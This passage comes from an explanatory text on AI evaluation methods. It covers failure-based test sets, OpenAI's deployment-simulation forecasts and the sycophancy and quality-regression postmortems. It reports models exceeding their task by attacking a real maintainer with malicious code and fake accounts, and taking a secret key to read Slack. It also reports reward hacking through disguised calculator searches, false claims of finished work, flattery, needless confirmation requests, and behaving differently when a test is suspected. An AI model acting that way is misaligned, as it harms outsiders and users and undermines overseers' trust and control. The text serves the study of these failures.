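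### One success in three, or three in three

As with the order-cancellation agent, the team has to decide whether one success is enough or the assistant must succeed every time. Engineers call the chance of at least one pass in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of passing all k attempts pass^k. If the assistant has a 75% chance of passing each of three independent attempts, pass@3 is 98% (1 − 0.25³) and pass^3 is 42% (0.75³). When the assistant cites court cases, pass^k matters more because most users can't tell which cases are real.

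A 75% average across many cases isn't enough to calculate either measure. The model might pass each case three times out of four, or it might always pass three-quarters of the cases and always fail the rest. In the second situation, both measures would be 75% regardless of the number of attempts. The two situations need different fixes, and you can only distinguish them by running each case repeatedly. They also cause different problems for anyone who builds a test from past failures.

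### How the choice of cases can fake an improvement

Suppose the team runs 1,000 prompts once each, and the assistant has a 10% chance of inventing a source on every one of them. About 100 prompts fail, and the team makes these its test. The next day it runs the test again without having changed anything. Each prompt still has a 90% chance of passing, so the assistant passes about 90 of the 100. The score seems to have risen from 0% to 90%, and a team that had changed something overnight would probably take the credit. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which has nothing to do with regression tests.)

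The remedy is to rerun the selected prompts before attempting a fix and count only the new results. The team could add a prompt to the test only if it fails at least 5 of 10 new runs. A prompt that fails 10% of the time would qualify about once in 600 tries, and one that fails 80% of the time would almost always qualify. This rule is too strict for severe failures, since a question that the model answers with a fatal dose one time in ten belongs in the test. The team should keep such cases, run them many times and compare the failure rates before and after the fix.

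A test built from one model's failures is biased against that model, even with repeated runs. Suppose an old model and a new model are equally good. Each always fails its own 100 of the 1,000 prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. If the team builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0%, while the new model fails only about 10 of those prompts and scores about 90%.

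| Prompts in the test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that the old model fails | 0% | 90% |
| The 900 that the old model passes | 100% | 90% |
| The 190 that at least one of them fails | 47% | 47% |

The regression suite in the third row has the opposite bias. A team that tests only prompts the old model passed will conclude that an equally good new model is worse. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gaps will usually be smaller than those in the table. But if the new model failed half of the 100 prompts that the old model failed, it would still score 50% against the old model's 0%.

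Collecting failures from both models makes the comparison fair, as the last row shows, but only for models that contributed cases. A third model of the same quality, with its own unrelated weaknesses, would fail about 19 of the 190 prompts and score 90%. The same problem affects any collection of older models' failures, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. The team should also run the old and new models side by side on an ordinary sample of prompts.

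Zapier's own tests were biased against new models. Wilinski and Balocco found that models they considered stronger did worse on them. Many of the tests checked only the agent's next step, and the expected step came from runs of the model Zapier was already using, so a different model could fail for taking another route to the goal. In one comparison, Claude tended to go ahead and act, while Gemini asked follow-up questions and sought confirmation. A test that accepted only one particular next step could easily favour one of them.

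Zapier kept the narrow tests for fixing specific bugs, but to compare models it began letting agents finish the whole job in a synthetic copy of a customer's setup. An AI grader then judged the result using a note a person wrote for that case. Following one such note, the grader checks whether the agent noticed an error from the calendar and tried again. These tests can take up to an hour to run. Wilinski and Balocco don't say how much the tests improved Zapier's choices, and they leave the final decision to an experiment on live users.

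### Tests from one person's work

An individual can also build a useful set of tests. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) presents nearly 100 tests drawn from past conversations with AI models, including speeding up a Python function by rewriting it in C and identifying an obscure file format. When a request depended too much on its context, Carlini wrote a simpler question that kept the essential difficulty.

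Most of the tests run the model's code and check what it does. In one, the model has to write a program that draws an American flag. The test runs the program, gives the picture to a second model that can read images, and checks whether that model's description mentions the United States. This accepts any program that draws a recognisable flag, though it depends on how well the second model reads images.

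Carlini says this isn't a good benchmark of general ability, and doesn't care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. That's reasonable for a single user, because a remembered answer is just as useful. Contamination would still be a problem, since a model trained on the published tests could do well on them and badly on Carlini's next request.

The maintainers of a software library could write a benchmark in the same way. They see which questions people keep asking after an AI assistant gives them outdated or broken code, and they know the right answers. Their tests would be very useful for choosing a model to use with that library, though of little use for judging models in general.

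### A serious incident rebuilt as a test

Some failures are too dangerous to reproduce as they happened. One occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted.

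Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the incident offline, with a simulator responding to every action. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it regularly replaces its history with a summary. The researchers stopped the replay just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

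After about four edits, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and outside its task more often than not. The edits did not change its behavior, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A test that only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have missed the failure.

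Most of the other models in the replay showed a similar gap between words and actions, but its size depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Anthropic ran its own replay, starting from a particular point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

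A replay shows only what happens in one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also generated 100 different scenarios in which an agent could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. The scenarios imitate something Mythos 5 had done, which may account for part of its lead but not for GPT-6 Astra's 32%. That result is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one model or company.

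The low rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5 mostly stopped because it considered an attack harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these reasons, so evaluators should read some of the passing transcripts as well as the failures.

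AISI had already used this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still sometimes completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems. AISI concluded that past incidents are valuable for testing new models, but that evaluators also need ways to find failures no earlier model has shown.

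Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they suspected a test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. In 89% of runs, it correctly said that the responses from its tools were fabricated. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, since it can't safely give these models another real maintainer to attack.

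## Replaying real conversations with a new model

The attack scenarios and the invented-source tests start from known failures. OpenAI also tests new models on ordinary conversations, most of which went well the first time. In deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers messages that users sent to its predecessor, and graders count how often its replies fail.

### The five steps

Williams and colleagues break the method into five steps. The makers of the invented assistant could follow them before replacing their current model.

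1. Sample past conversations evenly. The team picks 100,000 of last month's user messages at random. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it, starting with the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those after release.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure. AI judges look for bad behaviour that isn't yet on the team's list.
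4. Estimate the prevalence of each kind. The team settles on a grader for each failure and counts. If 5,000 of the replies flatter a user about a bad plan, it forecasts a rate of 5%.
5. Check the forecasts after release. The same graders read a random sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the rates.

The main advantage of replaying conversations is scale. If one reply in 2,000 contains a wrong drug dose, a person who reads 500 conversations will probably see none, but 100,000 replies will contain about 50. The grader has to be very accurate, though, because wrongly flagging even one good reply in 1,000 would add about 100 false alarms to those 50 real cases.

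Each replay stops after one reply, because the user's next message in the record responds to what the old model wrote. A developer could have an AI play the user and continue the conversation, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that extra turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This finding may not hold for harms that build up slowly, since the graders labelled only the final reply.

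### OpenAI's test on 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers simulated each of the last three models on conversations from the model before it.

The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content that OpenAI's rules restrict, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, the API, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about how the model handles, for example, a contract that a lawyer uploads.

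The researchers made their GPT-5.4 forecasts blind and those for the two earlier models in hindsight. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, improved their software, and registered a second set in April, before any of them had looked at the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would produce much of that correlation.

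### Old failures as forecasters

OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that earlier models failed. Comparing it with deployment simulation therefore directly tests how well past failures predict future ones.

The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content: hate, harassment, extremism, graphic violence, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and help with violent or non-violent wrongdoing. It excludes the dishonest behaviours, for which Challenging Prompts has no cases. Across three new models, this gives 27 changes in the real rate. The simulation predicted the direction of 20 correctly, and Challenging Prompts 16. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7, as mentioned earlier.

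Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts, a gap that could easily be luck. But the three misses show that models can saturate a collection of old failures, as they can a benchmark, even while the real failure rate rises.

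The same thing happened with non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every prompt. Williams and colleagues had converted test scores into expected rates by fitting a line to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. The line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. Because the line was fitted to only three models, a better conversion might produce more accurate predictions from the same scores.

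Challenging Prompts also predicted the wrong direction of change in violent wrongdoing for all three new models. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of those prompts, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5, but its rate of such failures in real use was 44% lower than GPT-5's. The prompts came from conversations in which earlier models had failed, and a new model can do worse on those while doing better on everything else.

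The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did for six of the nine kinds. The original count was eight, but the researchers then found and corrected an error that had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. They say the remaining advantage shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

A set of difficult prompts is also sensitive to grading mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hate prompts, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

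### Assuming that nothing changes

The cheapest forecast is that every failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation didn't beat this overall. It was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. Some of the forecasts were excellent and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
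|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to have finished when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| States as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Uses the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

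The rate of false statements about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed this increase. But the simulation did not predict the rise in emotional dependence, which increased by a factor of 2.5.

The rates of eleven kinds of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of them the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. For the nine steadier kinds, it was closer for only three. This is to be expected, because the simulation has errors of its own and the old rate is very hard to beat when little has changed. Nobody knows before a release which failure rates will stay steady, so a developer who sees a large forecast change has good reason to investigate it but can't be confident that it will happen.

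Failure rates in real use also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI's edits to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts used a longer period.

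### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table describes what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model types a calculation into its browser tool, which makes it look as if it is searching the web. A user who asks ChatGPT for 18% of 2,350 might then trust the answer more, believing it came from a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

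The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the replay setup. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

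The researchers suspect the trouble came from software that differed from what live ChatGPT uses, and they have since addressed that difference. This is plausible, since the behaviour depends on a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in replays with GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be more reassuring if OpenAI had also shown that the new setup reproduces the behaviour in a model known to have it.

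The search for new kinds of failure did better. When the researchers ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, so it would have alerted OpenAI before the release. But they ran the search in hindsight, and calculator hacking was easy to find because it was GPT-5.1's most common misbehaviour among those they tracked.

The search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and very rarely fewer than 10 times. Their conclusion assumes that the search detects anything that occurs at least 10 times, and its rediscovery of one known behaviour is little evidence for that.

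### Forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI has since started comparing replays from both the old and new models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with each model. Suppose the replay setup halves the rate of some failure. The old model's real rate is 100 per 100,000, its replay gives 50, and the new model's replay gives 75. Comparing 75 with 100 would suggest an improvement, while comparing 75 with 50 correctly shows a 50% increase. This method works only if the setup distorts both models' behaviour equally.

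The replays forecast about as much forbidden content as before on average, with 40% more sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. They also forecast about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many kinds of failure. At that threshold, testing 20 kinds would produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

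OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates after release, because it had changed its software too much by the time it published the GPT-5.6 results. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. Without them, readers know how well the method did on GPT-5.4 but not whether the later changes made it more accurate.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Real conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with transcripts from GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Another AI grader checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test, and a third looked for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

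| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

On each traditional test, including two of OpenAI's private ones, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

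A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Almost all the AIME transcripts were recognisable as tests, yet the model seldom reasoned about grading while solving the problems. Recognising a test also can't give a model the answer to a hard mathematics question, although the model could deliberately do badly. Recognition is a greater danger in tests of honesty or obedience, because a model can pass those by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already affected alignment test results.

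Models can recognise handwritten tests of past failures as tests, just as they can with benchmarks. The engineer cut the tenant's conversation down to a two-sentence question and a recorded timeout, which made the cause easier to see but probably also made the case easier to recognise as a test. This is another reason to keep the full conversation. Models should recognise Challenging Prompts less often, because its prompts come from real use. Its weaker forecasts probably come from the choice of conversations rather than from models recognising them.

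### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and databases as they were at the time. A developer usually can't recreate all of this. It also can't give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because the model might delete someone's data or leak a password, the kinds of failure the test is meant to predict.

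OpenAI's partial solution is to have a second AI model imitate the tools. If the new agent runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four aids:

- the original transcript, so that the same command gets the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
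- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so the result may be worse on other kinds of work. The original transcript also helps less when the new agent takes a different route from the old one.

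For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replays forecast a rise in serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw a similar-sized rise when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, but it wasn't purely a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. If each flag were equally likely to come from either model, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one of Astra's flagged continuations, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used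 the key to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

The reason Astra had fewer flags is less clear. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had worked on. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this excluded only tasks where a model put its awareness into words. The grader also relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may well behave better than Sol, but part of the drop could come from misbehaviour the grader missed.

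Replays can seem artificial to a model for reasons unrelated to the simulator. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant said that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, even in real use. The problem seems to be growing with newer models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

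### What outsiders can do

Independent researchers can replay public conversations, though they can't use ChatGPT's private ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

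Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. For a failure that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, errors of that size would give forecasts of 41 or 244 from WildChat and 57 or 175 from the private data. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes them useful for rough comparisons but not accurate enough to rank models with similar failure rates.

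*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate, although the original conversations predate the behaviour by years. Errors were much larger for failures involving agents and tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

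Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. If a model states a guess as a fact, the grader may need the reasoning to know that it was a guess.

AI companies can't share their users' chats with each other, so public conversations allow comparisons that private ones rarely permit. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour in artificial conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

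The agreement is surprising, since everyday chats contain few high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and got nearly the same order when they used o3 as the judge instead. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that both judges favour OpenAI's models.

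Developers therefore have a large advantage in forecasting their own models' failures. They have the recent conversations and the full reasoning, choose the graders, and decide which results to publish. An outsider whose forecast differs from OpenAI's can't easily tell whether OpenAI is wrong or WildChat is out of date. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check public collections against their private data and to support newer collections that include agents at work. A developer could also run an outsider's grader on its private conversations and publish only the counts. This would give outsiders a say in what counts as a failure without exposing anyone's chats.

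Businesses that build on these models are better placed to replay real conversations than independent researchers. The shop with the order-cancellation agent has its own transcripts, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations wouldn't include. Before it switches to a cheaper model, it could replay a few thousand of last month's requests against a copy of the order database, so that mistakes don't cancel real orders.

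## Deciding on a release when scores and users disagree

A careful replay may not settle whether the shop should switch, because the cheaper model could handle last month's requests well and still annoy the customers who deal with it every day. In three cases between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shipped changes that had passed their internal checks, and users then complained that the product had got worse. Each time, the company published a postmortem on what went wrong and why. These postmortems are unusually detailed, but they are the companies' own accounts.

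### GPT-4o, April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes to GPT-4o's training, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. OpenAI also began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

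OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch to catch problems other checks miss. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew of a specific concern that it could have tested before launch. It released the update anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

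Public complaints started immediately. Willison (2025) highlighted a case in which ChatGPT called a Reddit user's deliberately disgusting business idea genius and advised the user to put $30,000 into it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

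Finding the cause took a few days longer. On May 2 OpenAI gave its early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made this worse. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that a model trained on several rewards will learn to maximize whichever is easiest to earn, and that user approval is easy to earn. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

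The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it had the same bias as the training. People who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, and they also prefer the flattering version in a trial. User signals therefore helped cause the fault, although they also helped expose it. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much people liked HH.

The complaints don't show that most users disliked HH either, since people who post online are a vocal minority. Lambert suggests the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. But OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, so it had grounds to withdraw the update whatever the majority thought.

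Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' judgement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

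The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI had added a test for flattery, but it still had a commercial reason to please people. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

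### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's case involved no new model. As Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains, three bugs appeared in the systems that run Claude:

- From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.
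- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, new code for choosing each next word exposed a fault that sometimes ruled out the most likely word. An older workaround had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that the underlying problem was solved.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group, but none of these caught the bugs. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The same prompt could also trigger the word-choice bug on one request and not on the next. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

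Anthropic would have had trouble detecting the routing bug with a benchmark, even one run on the live system. Of 500 questions, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. If Claude had failed all four, its score would have dropped by 0.8 percentage points, less than half the standard error of a typical score on a test of that size.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were contradictory because most people were still getting normal answers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, go wrong. If the errors were spread at random, about a third of the users would get at least one bad answer, and few would be concerned. With perfectly sticky routing, eight users would get only bad answers, and the other 992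 would see Claude working normally.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and fixed the routing on September 4, thirty days after the bug appeared. Complaints had jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change seemed ordinary. Privacy rules also slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

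Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic received more complaints, this time about its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model.

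| Change | In effect | Tests before release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug that kept clearing it on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews and automated tests | It forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
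| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 in a final answer | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing | It wrote worse code |

Test results and user reports both showed lower quality at medium reasoning effort, which Anthropic had made the default. The disagreement was about whether the extra speed was worth the loss in quality, which no one can determine from a score. Anthropic made the setting more visible, and most users stayed on medium. That is weak evidence that they were happy with it, because people tend to leave default settings alone. Anthropic restored the higher default after more customers complained.

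The clearing bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When engineers later had Claude review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it.

The original tests were too narrow to catch the effect of the word limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit immediately. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, an evaluator who gave each version separate tasks would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. One bad result among many tests can also be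 due to chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Removing one sentence from the instructions also has little downside.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so anyone benchmarking the models through the API during those weeks would have seen normal scores while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Users were often right about the decline without knowing its cause. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that instances of the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March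 to about 10 a day. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one suspected change, which hid the model's reasoning from users, affected only the display. Laurenzo's data were still good evidence that something had changed.

Anthropic's early response made matters worse. The company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). It finished fixing all three problems 47 days after the first change.

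More of Anthropic's staff will now use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its instructions will go through a broad set of tests for each model. Anthropic also promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the product less intelligent, with "soak periods" to wait for problems to appear before going further.

### Why early complaints look like noise

Both of Anthropic's postmortems mention that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose users usually complain in 0.5% of conversations, and a faulty version raises this to 0.7%. To detect the rise, a developer could compare the new version with the old one. The number of conversations it needs in each group is

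n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives about 23,400 conversations per group.

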